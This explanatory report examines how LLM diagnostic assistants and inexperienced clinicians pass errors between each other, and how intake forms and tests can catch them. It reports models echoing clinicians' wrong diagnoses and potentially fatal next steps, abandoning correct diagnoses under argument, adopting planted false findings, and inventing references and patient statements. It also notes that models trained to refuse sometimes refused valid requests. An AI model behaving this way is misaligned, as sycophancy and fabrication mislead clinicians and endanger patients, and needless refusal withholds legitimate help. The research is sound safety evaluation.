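# Diagnostic AI assistants and inexperienced clinicians: how errors pass between them and how to catch them

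## How a wrong diagnosis passes from clinician to assistant and back

A diagnostic assistant is software that suggests diagnoses and next steps to a clinician. Recent ones usually run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces answers in ordinary language. The clinician describes the patient, and the assistant returns a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings (a differential diagnosis) and a list of next steps (tests, referrals or treatments). For example, Lopez, Everett and colleagues instructed their models to return three to seven diagnoses in order of likelihood and a numbered list of next diagnostic steps (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, 2026).

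Hospitals already have such tools. *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (OpenAI, 2026) named eight American health systems that were rolling out ChatGPT for Healthcare, including Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai. It also showed an interface with a table of candidate diagnoses, their likelihoods and cited sources. Individual clinicians in the United States can get a free version, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists "reasoning through differentials" among its common uses. Since September 2026, hospitals have also been able to connect the assistant to their Epic electronic records, so that appointment notes, laboratory results and medication lists reach the model without anyone retyping them (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026).

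Developers and hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the assistant's errors by reviewing its output before anyone acts on it, an arrangement usually called the human in the loop. OpenAI tells users that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information as appropriate. A Dubai hospital that bought software for reading chest X-rays and brain scans (imaging AI, not an LLM) likewise leaves final interpretation and responsibility with the radiologist, according to Khaleej Times' *King's College Hospital London Dubai introduces AI support for chest X-rays* (2026). One advantage of this arrangement is that the clinician can go back and look at the patient, which the software cannot do. Another is that an identifiable person is accountable. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a clinician's own reasoning belongs to an identified licence holder,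 while responsibility for algorithmic advice is spread across developers, hospitals and users.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" but warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Filtering well depends mostly on expertise, which inexperienced clinicians have less of. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that clinicians working with AMIE, an experimental diagnostic LLM, rejected suggestions they judged inaccurate or irrelevant, and attributes this to their expertise.

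"Inexperienced" here means lacking experience with the kind of case at hand, so it can describe some very senior clinicians as well as students and trainees. In HSSIB's *Delayed recognition of acute aortic dissection*, an English safety investigation into a patient's death, the practitioner who took over the patient's care in the emergency department had 22 years' experience as a nurse but less than one year in emergency care. Nearly all clinicians are inexperienced with rare conditions. *Acute aortic syndrome* (Goodacre, Lechene and colleagues, 2024) cites data from a group of American emergency departments where aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, accounted for about one in every 980 visits for non-traumatic chest pain. It adds that a general practitioner may never see a case.

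### Three routes in

**Missing or false findings.** The assistant works from a description, and if a finding is missing from it, the assistant usually cannot tell whether the patient did not have it, nobody checked for it, or somebody saw it and did not write it down. Someone other than the person typing may have left it out. In the death that HSSIB investigated, which involved no AI, the practitioner picked up the patient from an electronic board, without a handover, and relied on the triage note, which described chest pain that had subsided to a dull ache, scored 1 out of 10. The patient's partner recalled that by the time he got home the pain had moved to his upper back, between the shoulder blades. An assistant with access to the record would have worked from the same triage note. Connecting assistants to records therefore avoids typing errors but can pass on errors already in the record.

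Clinicians often tell the assistant what they suspect and what they plan to do. If they are wrong, the assistant can adopt the error through anchoring, which is the tendency of both people and models to give too much weight to the first diagnosis they see. Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" when a model includes more of the clinician's diagnoses or next steps in its output than it would have produced alone. A model and a clinician often agree because both are right, so the researchers first ran each case without the clinician's input and counted only the increase in overlap after adding it. "Echoing" means that the assistant repeats a particular item from the clinician, such as a drug, as if it were its own idea. Steering occurred even though the instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

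Content steering is similar to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right, and the two may well share a cause in training. Lopez and colleagues separate them because they look different to the clinician. A careful clinician can discount a statement like "I agree with your assessment." It is much harder to discount a differential diagnosis that contains the clinician's own guess under a heading that presents it as independent analysis.

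An assistant may start with the right diagnosis and abandon it when the user disagrees. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested this with simulated patients who pressed a wrong belief over three turns. When that belief closely resembled the correct diagnosis, the models on average switched their leading diagnosis to it in 32.1% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's close-but-wrong belief in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so pressure can make a model abandon a correct diagnosis without adopting the user's. A clinician's belief might influence the models more or less than a patient's. Follow-up questions may be enough to mislead a model even when the user doesn't argue. Several clinicians in the AMIE study noticed that their questions could lead the model to different conclusions that the evidence did not support. They recognised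 the conclusions as unsupported, which an inexperienced clinician may find difficult.

### The route back

Whether the error began with the clinician or the assistant, the assistant's output looks like a second opinion. Two biases make the clinician more likely to accept the error. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes, so clinicians may check output less when it matches their suspicion than when it contradicts it. When the assistant repeats the clinician's own guess, the clinician ends up more confident in it.

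Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 7 to 3. A colleague examines the patient separately. This colleague names that diagnosis in 80% of cases where it is correct and in 20% of cases where it is not, so agreement multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, and the doctor can reasonably be about 90% sure. Now replace the colleague with an assistant that always returns the diagnosis it was given. It would have agreed either way, the multiplier is 1, and the doctor should still be 70% sure. An assistant that copies half the time and otherwise does as well as the colleague falls in between:

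(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

That justifies about 78%. The trouble is that the answer on the screen does not reveal which multiplier applies. (Nor does an absence of copying settle the matter. If the doctor and the assistant both work from the same faulty note, they can make the same error separately, and their agreement is again worth less than it looks.)

The assistant's stated confidence may not help the clinician spot the error either. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five LLMs 200 diagnostic scenarios. When the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist, the models' self-reported confidence did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

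Even senior doctors can get this kind of agreement from an assistant. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes a Mayo Clinic cardiologist, Paul Friedman, who believed that a patient could safely have a defibrillator implanted a few days after heart surgery and asked ChatGPT for case studies. It returned several realistic references supporting the plan. A colleague searched for them and found that none existed. OpenAI told the newspaper that its newer models are much more accurate. Fabricated references are also easier to check than a plausible differential diagnosis, because a clinician can look them up.

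Less is known about how often a wrong diagnosis passes from clinician to assistant and back in practice. Lopez and colleagues measured how clinicians' input affected the models, but not how the models' answers then affected clinicians. They suggest that trainees may be the most exposed. Evidence on errors passing from assistant to clinician comes from other experiments, including one in Sánchez's review in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

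### An invented case: the missed dissection

In an invented case, a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with chest pain. He tells a first-year resident (a doctor in the first year of specialist training) that the pain began suddenly, felt like something tearing, and went through to his back. A nurse measures his blood pressure as 168/95 in the right arm and 132/80 in the left. He has an aortic dissection. The resident has never seen one, attributes the back pain to a strained muscle, and copies only the right-arm reading into the assistant.

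| Step | What reaches the assistant | What comes back | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident enters the findings | Man of 58, chest pain for two hours, sweating, smoker, blood pressure 168/95, non-specific changes on the heart tracing | Nothing yet | A required question about the character and spread of the pain, and about pressure in both arms |
| The resident adds "heart attack" and proposes a blood thinner (a drug that hinders clotting) | The same findings, plus a diagnosis and a plan | Heart attack first, dissection fourth; the blood thinner appears among the next steps | An answer from the findings alone, before the resident's opinion goes in |
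| The resident objects that dissection is rare and nothing in the note points to it | An argument that relies on the resident's own omission | A shorter list, without dissection | A request for the missing findings before the assistant drops a dangerous diagnosis |
| The resident reads the final answer | No new information | Apparent agreement on diagnosis and treatment | A label showing which items the resident supplied |
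| The resident prepares to order the drug | No new information | No warning | A senior doctor who talks to the patient first |

The omissions do most of the damage. Doctors can estimate the risk of dissection with a simple score that Goodacre and colleagues set out, which gives one point each for a high-risk condition, a high-risk pain feature and a high-risk examination finding. Sudden or tearing pain earns a point, and so does a difference in blood pressure between the arms. At the bedside this man scores two, which points to CT angiography, the scan that settles the diagnosis. In the resident's note he scores zero, which points to no further testing for dissection. An assistant could apply the score perfectly and still send him the wrong way. (The arm measurement has limits of its own. In the death that HSSIB investigated, the ambulance crew took two readings, found them similar, and the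 man had a dissection anyway.)

"Heart attack" is an understandable guess. *Acute Aortic Dissection* (Migliaccio and Malinda, 2025) reports that dissection is about 80 times less common than heart attack in the United States. Goodacre and colleagues cite a review in which one in three patients with a dissection first received another diagnosis. They also describe a real case in which an emergency department first diagnosed a woman with sudden tearing pain as having a panic attack. Nobody compared the blood pressure in her arms, and she was scanned only after a different clinician reassessed her, six hours after she arrived.

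Lost time may do more harm than the blood thinner in the resident's plan, though there is good reason to avoid the drug. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* warns that the standard drug treatment for a suspected heart attack can be fatal in dissection, and *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection* adds that such drugs raise the risk of bleeding around surgery and make the decision to operate harder. The evidence on deaths is weaker than these warnings suggest. *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients* (Hori, Morikawa and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective study of 685 patients, found no significant difference in hospital deaths between those who were already taking such drugs when the dissection began and those who were not. On delay, Goodacre and colleagues cite mortality of 20%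 with surgery within four hours of diagnosis and 67% at eight to twelve hours, for tears in the first part of the aorta.

### The opposite hope

The assistant could also have helped in this case. A resident who has never seen a dissection may not think of it, but an LLM can suggest it without that experience. If the resident had entered the tearing pain and both blood pressures without offering an opinion, those findings would have justified putting dissection near the top of the assistant's list of possible diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues describe a common hope that LLMs in medicine will act as a safety net, catching missed diagnoses and lifting less experienced clinicians towards expert performance.

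There is evidence that AI assistants can act as a safety net. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, found that clinicians using conventional resources scored 75% on average, while the two groups that worked with an AI system scored 82% and 85%. The AI also reduced the number of very low scores, as a safety net should. OpenAI, which sells the models involved, cites a study with Penda Health in which an assistant built on them reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care. Other results are less encouraging. Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, so most of its advantage did not carry over to the physicians' answers.

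Both trials used written patient cases (vignettes). *From Tool to Teammate* included the history, physical examination and laboratory results in its vignettes. Every participant was therefore given findings equivalent to the tearing pain and both blood pressures, so the trial could not show what an assistant does for a clinician who leaves such findings out.

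## Checking the facts the clinician gives the assistant

On a ward, the clinician has to question and examine the patient and decide what to write down, rather than starting from a finished vignette. The assistant receives only what is in the note. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second reader reduces error only when it fails on different cases from the first, and a faulty note makes it less likely that their failures will differ.

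A note can omit a finding or record it wrongly, and the two errors need different checks. Software can detect an omission by comparing the note with a list of expected findings. A wrong finding is harder to detect because it looks like any other finding. For example, a trainee who misses a faint murmur might type "heart sounds normal", which is what a cardiologist would type after hearing a normal heart. The assistant cannot listen to the heart, so it cannot tell from those words whether the trainee missed a murmur.

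Inexperience makes both faults more likely. Hearing a faint murmur takes practice. Omissions have more to do with what the clinician suspects, because there isn't time to ask about every condition. A doctor who has never seen an aortic dissection has less reason to ask a patient with chest pain how quickly the pain came on and where it spread, or to write it down if the patient mentions a tearing feeling. So an inexperienced clinician's note tends to leave out information about diagnoses the clinician hasn't considered, which are the ones the assistant is supposed to suggest.

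This argument rests on how doctors take histories, and direct measurements are harder to find. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, asked four hospital doctors to diagnose 80 real patients from complete records. The German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%, a small gap that language and national guidelines may partly explain. Since everyone received the same findings, the comparison could not show who would have gathered them better. A direct test would have a trainee and a specialist each take a history from the same patient, then give both histories to the same assistant. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) examined whether the quality of models' answers varied with the length of the prompt and with whether participants posed as medical professionals or as patients.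 But posing as a doctor changes only the wording of a prompt, without adding the findings a doctor would have looked for.

### When findings are missing

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested how GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini handle missing clinical information. They simulated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. A complete conversation covered 40 clinical features. They cut others to 80, 60, 40 or 20% of that, so the shortest covered eight. They gave the models the transcripts and asked for a differential diagnosis, decisions about three tests and two drugs, and how soon the patient should be seen.

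With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in 97.5% of its lists and GPT-5-mini in 84.9%. With only eight features, both still listed migraine whenever it was the correct diagnosis, but accuracy for several dangerous conditions, including meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), fell to 50% or lower.

A careful doctor who knew eight facts out of 40 would ask more questions, consider more diagnoses or send the patient to hospital to be safe. The models mostly did none of this:

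| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of it | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Recommended self-care or routine follow-up for an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Auger and Scott attribute this to the models treating a finding nobody mentioned as one the patient doesn't have. When the hallmark of a dangerous condition is missing from the text, a common, harmless condition fits best. The models could have detected the gaps because the transcripts included the doctor's questions, and so showed what the doctor had not asked, which a typed note usually doesn't.

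The numbers warrant caution. The question about urgency offered four answers, from immediate attendance to self-care, with no option to ask for more information, so it measured which way the models lean when they have to choose. Each percentage in the table's last row rests on roughly 40 simulated patients. One of the paper's most alarming results probably rests on about two. With 40% of the history or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every subarachnoid haemorrhage whose timing called for one. The estimate of two comes from the percentages for that group, which fit a total of 16 patients, with two rejections by GPT-5.2 and three by GPT-5-mini.

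The simulation may also understate how much missing findings mislead an assistant, because it dropped questions from a standard list without regard to what the doctor suspected. An inexperienced clinician who suspects a heart attack will ask about signs of a heart attack and skip the other questions. The resulting note could mislead an assistant more than a random selection of findings would, even if both contained 80% of them.

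More information doesn't always help, at least with older models. Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 and models derived from it the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions. One model was 21.6 percentage points more accurate on pancreatitis when it was given the laboratory results without the examination and scans. Changing only the order of the examination, laboratory results and scan reports also changed that model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. The best order depended on the disease, so a clinician would have had to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order.

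Those results are now dated. Amoei and colleagues still list sensitivity to order among the failures of clinical LLMs, but the evidence they cite for it is the Llama 2 experiment. GPT-5.2's high accuracy on complete transcripts suggests that newer models handle large amounts of information better, though that experiment did not test reordering. A hospital can test its own assistant with little effort by shuffling the sections of several hundred past cases and comparing the answers with those for the original order.

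### When findings are false

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one invented detail in each of 300 vignettes. These details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). Six large language models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82% of their answers, depending on the model. A warning in the prompt that the input might be inaccurate reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%.

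In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5. It adopted the planted detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. With a warning prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%.

That last figure is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much a warning would help a model catch a trainee's errors. Serum neurostatin appears in no textbook, so a model warned about false information can detect it. If a resident types that blood pressure is equal in both arms when it isn't, the statement looks plausible even after a warning. At best, the model can detect that it conflicts with something else in the record.

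Sometimes the question itself contains the false fact. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to explain why one drug was better than another when both names referred to the same drug. An example would be asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The researchers knew from earlier work that the models could match the names, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 when told it could refuse, and 47 when also reminded to recall the facts about the drugs first.

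These are older models and the requests were about drug names, so the rates don't transfer to diagnosis, but requests about diagnosis can take the same form. A resident who asks which painkiller suits a 58-year-old man with a strained back muscle has already assumed the diagnosis, and a helpful answer about painkillers leaves that diagnosis unquestioned. Reminders to check the facts worked because Chen and colleagues knew which fact was wrong. They point out that nobody can write such a reminder in advance for every possible error.

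### The trial with lay users

Bean and colleagues ran a large trial in which lay people used LLMs for medical problems. The models did well on their own, but according to Lopez and colleagues' summary of this research, people who used them were no better at identifying conditions or choosing where to seek care. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, cites the same trial to argue that tests of medical knowledge cannot explain such failures.

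Some of the loss may occur because users leave out details the model needs, and some because users don't take up the right condition when the model names it. The gap between the model's score and the users' final score combines the two. To separate them, researchers have to read the conversations and count how often the right condition appeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model identifies 90% of conditions from the full case and names the right one in 60% of conversations, and that 40% of users end up with the right answer. Then 30 points were lost because the model didn't name the right condition in the conversation, and 20 because users didn't take it up. Better intake could recover some of the 30 points but none of the 20.

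*What's Up, Doc?* documents patients giving chatbots incomplete context in real conversations, which is some evidence of the first kind of loss. But it analyzes how people talk to chatbots and doesn't establish how many missed diagnoses resulted from the missing context.

The part about input probably applies to trainees too, but less strongly. A medical student knows the vocabulary, can examine the patient and will rarely forget to mention something as basic as a fever. But like the lay user, the student doesn't know which detail matters in an unfamiliar condition. The part about ignored output applies less well, because an inexperienced clinician may also make the opposite error and accept too much. The same ambiguity affects the trial in Sánchez's review in which GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who had access to it, because the vignettes were complete but the physicians may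 not have typed everything into the model.

### What to build at the point of entry

A structured intake form requires the clinician to enter particular findings before the assistant answers. The best evidence for it in this report is indirect. In Auger and Scott's simulation, GPT-5.2 sent 42.9% of emergencies to routine care or self-care when it had eight features and 7.0% when it had all 40, so completeness clearly matters. But the simulated doctor always recorded the answers correctly, and a hurried resident will sometimes record them incorrectly.

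Each field on the form should allow at least four answers: present, absent, not asked, and unable to assess (the patient may be unconscious). If the form treats a blank as "no", it can record an unasked question as a negative finding. Fields should also ask for observations and leave judgement for later. A resident who thinks the pain is muscular will answer "no" to "Any high-risk pain features?" but may answer correctly if the field asks for the patient's own description of how the pain began. The complaint, such as chest pain, should determine which form appears, not the suspected diagnosis. Otherwise, a resident who suspects a heart attack gets a heart attack form, which doesn't ask about blood pressure in the other arm.

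If each field takes five seconds to fill in, a form with ten fields takes under a minute, but one with 40 takes more than three, not counting the time spent asking the patient. This is a reason to keep the form short and limit it to findings that separate the dangerous causes of a complaint from the common ones. Clinicians are also more likely to click "absent" for every finding without checking when the form is long.

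Instead of using a fixed form, the assistant can ask only for what the note leaves out, which should take less time. But it is risky to let the model choose all the questions. The models Hager and colleagues tested were 11 to 13 points less accurate when they had to request findings than when they received them all at the start, and one model asked for a physical examination in only 63.9% of cases. This evidence is old, but the newer models Auger and Scott tested also seldom held back from answering when a history was sparse.

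Models that gather information can also invent it. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* counted 728 made-up patient statements and measurements when an AI agent called OpenManus worked through one set of simulated cases, an average of 3.4 per case. A filter caught 532 of them. The rest affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases, and inventions still affected the diagnosis in 36.0% of cases in the best of the modified versions. It seems safer to have ordinary software check the note against a fixed list of essential findings and let the model add questions. The screen should also show the clinician every finding the assistant is using, so that the clinician has a chance to notice an invented one. Clinicians can invent answers too, particularly if a question would send them back to the bedside.

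An assistant with access to the patient's record can compare what the clinician typed with what a nurse or a machine recorded, which takes the clinician almost no time. However, the record won't include a symptom that nobody asked about, and the software that reads it can add errors of its own. MDedge's *AI in Medicine* describes how Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, tested a tool that summarises patients' histories. He liked the time it saved, but noticed within a week that it was misinterpreting some of the histories. Records may also contain false medical claims. A trade report, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, summarises research on models' susceptibility to such claims in clinical notes and social media. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. An assistant that reads the record should therefore show the source and time of each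 important finding, so that a clinician can see, for example, that "pain settled" comes from a triage note written three hours ago.

The strictest design withholds a differential diagnosis until the clinician has supplied a minimum set of findings. Auger and Scott's results suggest that ordinary software, rather than the model, should enforce that minimum. They gave the models the option to answer "inappropriate to decide", but GPT-5.2 chose it only 13.8% of the time when four-fifths of the history was missing. Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse valid requests. After Chen and colleagues trained two models to reject illogical requests, one complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and the other with 12.

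Refusing to answer when findings are missing is also the design most likely to do harm in an emergency, when some findings can't be obtained and delay is dangerous. Clinicians who need an answer will enter a plausible value to get past the block, or use a chatbot on their phone that doesn't require the findings. A partial refusal avoids some of this. The assistant can still list diagnoses to consider and urgent actions, but it doesn't rank a dangerous diagnosis low or drop it without the findings that would justify doing so.

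### The intake check on the dissection case

The three-item risk score for aortic dissection shows how a partial refusal would work. In the invented case, the resident's note scored zero because ordinary scoring counts a missing item as zero. A better rule gives each unknown item a range:

| Item | From the resident's first note | After the intake check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk condition | Not recorded: 0 or 1 | None: 0 |
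| High-risk pain feature | Not recorded: 0 or 1 | Sudden and tearing: 1 |
| High-risk examination finding | One arm only: 0 or 1 | 168/95 right, 132/80 left: 1 |
| Total | Anywhere from 0 to 3 | 2 |

The total could still be anywhere from 0 to 3, which covers both "no further testing" and "scan now", so the score can't yet rule anything out. The assistant keeps dissection on the list and asks for the missing items. Getting the pressure in the other arm takes seconds because the nurse has already measured it, and an assistant connected to the record could find it without asking if the nurse entered both readings. But the man described the character of his pain only to the resident, so it is in no record, and the resident has to remember it or go back and ask.

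The check works if the resident answers honestly. Suppose instead that the resident, sure that the back pain is muscular, enters "ache, gradual onset" without asking again. The difference between the arms is still in the record, so the total is 1, or 2 if the man also has a high-risk condition, and dissection stays on the list. But if the left arm had not been measured either and the resident guessed "equal", the total for a man with no high-risk condition would be zero, and with every field complete, the two guesses would look like a full examination. Requiring the actual reading from each arm makes such a guess harder, and recording who took each reading and when lets somebody else check it.

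## Testing how the assistant responds to a clinician who is wrong

A clinician can steer the assistant toward a wrong diagnosis even when the findings in the note are complete and accurate. The resident in the dissection case might enter the tearing pain and both blood pressures, then add "probably a heart attack" and a plan to give a blood thinner. Before anyone uses the assistant on patients, a hospital can run the same case with and without that addition to see how much the answer changes.

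Lopez and colleagues tested how eight models respond to a clinician who is wrong. They ran a steering test, which gives the model a clinician's opinion along with the case, and an argument test, in which the clinician disputes the model's answer.

### The steering test

The cases come from the Case Records of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that describes patients who were hard to diagnose and then gives the reasoning that led to each diagnosis. A clinician reviewed 78 cases published between January 2024 and January 2026 and excluded 17, mainly because the opening presentation didn't contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. For the other 61, the researchers kept the history, examination, scans and laboratory results and cut everything from the first expert opinion onwards.

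Each model answered every case under three conditions:

- Alone, with only the findings.
- With expert reasoning, which added the differential diagnosis and next steps from the published discussion. The expert's list always included the right diagnosis.
- With flawed reasoning. The researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list, left the other diagnoses in place, and replaced the next steps with three to six that could delay the diagnosis or injure the patient.

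One patient was a young adult with severe anaemia caused by a failure to absorb vitamin B12 (pernicious anaemia). The expert version listed pernicious anaemia alongside viral infection, leukaemia and several other possibilities, and proposed measuring vitamin B12 and taking a bone marrow sample. The flawed version left only pernicious anaemia off the list, and proposed high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

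The list given to the model left out the right answer, which is a milder error than a resident insisting that the patient is having a heart attack. The next steps were worse than most residents would propose, because the researchers chose them for their potential to do harm.

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers ran every case 20 times per condition. They tested the eight models in 21 configurations, because several models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. That made 61 × 3 × 20 = 3,660 answers per configuration and nearly 77,000 in all. Another LLM, GPT-5.1, scored the answers. In the samples a clinician checked, at least 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

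The steering measure excludes the overlap that occurs when the models work alone, which would otherwise look like copying. Without seeing the clinician's list, the models matched at least three of its diagnoses in 65.8% of answers. After they saw the list, the figure was 93.5%. For next steps, the share of answers with three or more matches rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The researchers instructed the models to write an independent analysis, then a joint list showing who had proposed each item. They took the diagnoses only from the independent analysis, but the clinician's opinion still influenced it. An LLM generates text from everything in the conversation, so telling it to set a paragraph aside doesn't stop that paragraph from affecting the answer.

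A sycophancy test that looks only for stated agreement would miss this. Steering can also be useful, as when an expert's input puts the right diagnosis on the model's list. (The measure is looser for next steps than for diagnoses. GPT-5.1 searched the whole answer for them, including the joint list, so some of the steps it counted may have carried a label naming the clinician.)

### Effects on the diagnosis

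Averaged over the 21 configurations, flawed reasoning reduced the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points, and expert reasoning raised it by 20.4 points. The fall was statistically significant in 14 configurations and the rise in all 21. The table shows six of the 21 configurations. Lopez and colleagues list most of these rates separately for older and newer cases, and the table combines them.

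| Right diagnosis on the list | Alone | With expert reasoning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Hardly any of these models had a loss close to the 5.4-point average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, more than half of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Without GPT-4o and Llama, the two oldest models, the average loss is about 3 points. That figure also leaves out the two Qwen3 configurations, for which the supplement has no figures. GPT-5's loss shrank steadily as reasoning increased, from 10.4 points to 1.7.

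Checking only whether the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list also misses some of the harm, because a hurried resident may not read as far as the fifth item. Flawed reasoning made the right diagnosis less likely to appear among the top three in all 21 configurations, including those of Gemini 3 Pro.

### Harmful next steps

A clinician with at least five years' experience read each full case and rated the harm of every flawed next step as none, mild, moderate, severe or death, using World Health Organization categories. "Severe" covers major permanent harm and outcomes that need life-saving or other major treatment. "Death" means the step would probably cause death or bring it forward in the short term. A second clinician independently rated 114 of the 259 steps, and the two agreed on 78.1% of them. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. They removed 13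 steps rated harmless, which left 246.

| Severity of the step | Model repeated it in at least one of 20 runs | Model repeated it in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These are averages across the 21 configurations. They include a step only if the model endorsed it, so they exclude steps the model mentioned only to reject.

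The middle column counts a step if the model repeats it at least once in 20 answers, so the 32.1% overstates the chance that a clinician who proposes a fatal step will see it repeated in any one answer. A step that the model repeats in only 2% of its answers has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of turning up at least once in 20. The right-hand column understates the chance, because it leaves out a step that the model repeats in 40% of its answers.

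The figure that matters to a clinician is how often a single answer repeats the step, and the two columns put limits on it. For the death category, 5.3% of steps appeared in 11 to 20 of the 20 runs, and another 26.8% appeared in one to ten:

Lowest: 5.3% × 11/20 + 26.8% × 1/20 ≈ 4%

Highest: 5.3% × 20/20 + 26.8% × 10/20 ≈ 19%

The average model repeats a potentially fatal suggestion in roughly one in 25 to one in five answers. The severity figures, unlike the steering figures, don't subtract what the model recommended on its own, so they may include steps it would have proposed anyway.

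The choice of model makes a large difference here too. Ten configurations repeated each potentially fatal step in at most half of their runs. GPT-4o exceeded half for 29.6% of these steps and Llama for 33.3%, which match eight and nine steps out of 27.

The Gemini models were best at leaving out the experts' harmful next steps, but they also left out many helpful ones. They repeated only 51 to 55% of the helpful steps in most of their runs, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o. Lopez and colleagues found that models repeated fewer harmful steps when they were warned about the clinician's reasoning, or when only the steps that recurred across repeated answers were kept, though neither method worked reliably in the worst models.

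### When the clinician argues

The argument test began with conversations in which the model's list contained the right diagnosis. The researchers asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. The clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the main comparison, the clinician gave five supporting reasons from the case, and the model then had to keep or change its choice.

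Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when the clinician argues for the right one. Resilience is the share of initially right answers that a model keeps when the clinician argues for a wrong one.

| | Corrigibility | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% |
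| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% |

GPT-4o gives way to almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning gives way to few, whoever is right. Which of them is more dangerous depends on how often the clinician is right in a dispute. Call that share p, and suppose that the model starts out right in all the other disputes. The share of disputes in which the model finishes with the right diagnosis is then

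p × corrigibility + (1 − p) × resilience

| Clinician is right in | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of disputes | 22% | 61% | 80% |
| 50% of disputes | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% of disputes | 81% | 80% | 40% |

GPT-4o ends up with the right diagnosis almost exactly as often as the clinician does, so a clinician who gets it to change its answer has no reason to feel more confident. GPT-5 with reasoning protects clinicians who are usually wrong, but it does worse than the more flexible version once the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disputes.

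An experienced doctor can overrule an assistant that doesn't change its answer, but a trainee may well abandon a correct diagnosis if the assistant rejects it with a page of reasons.

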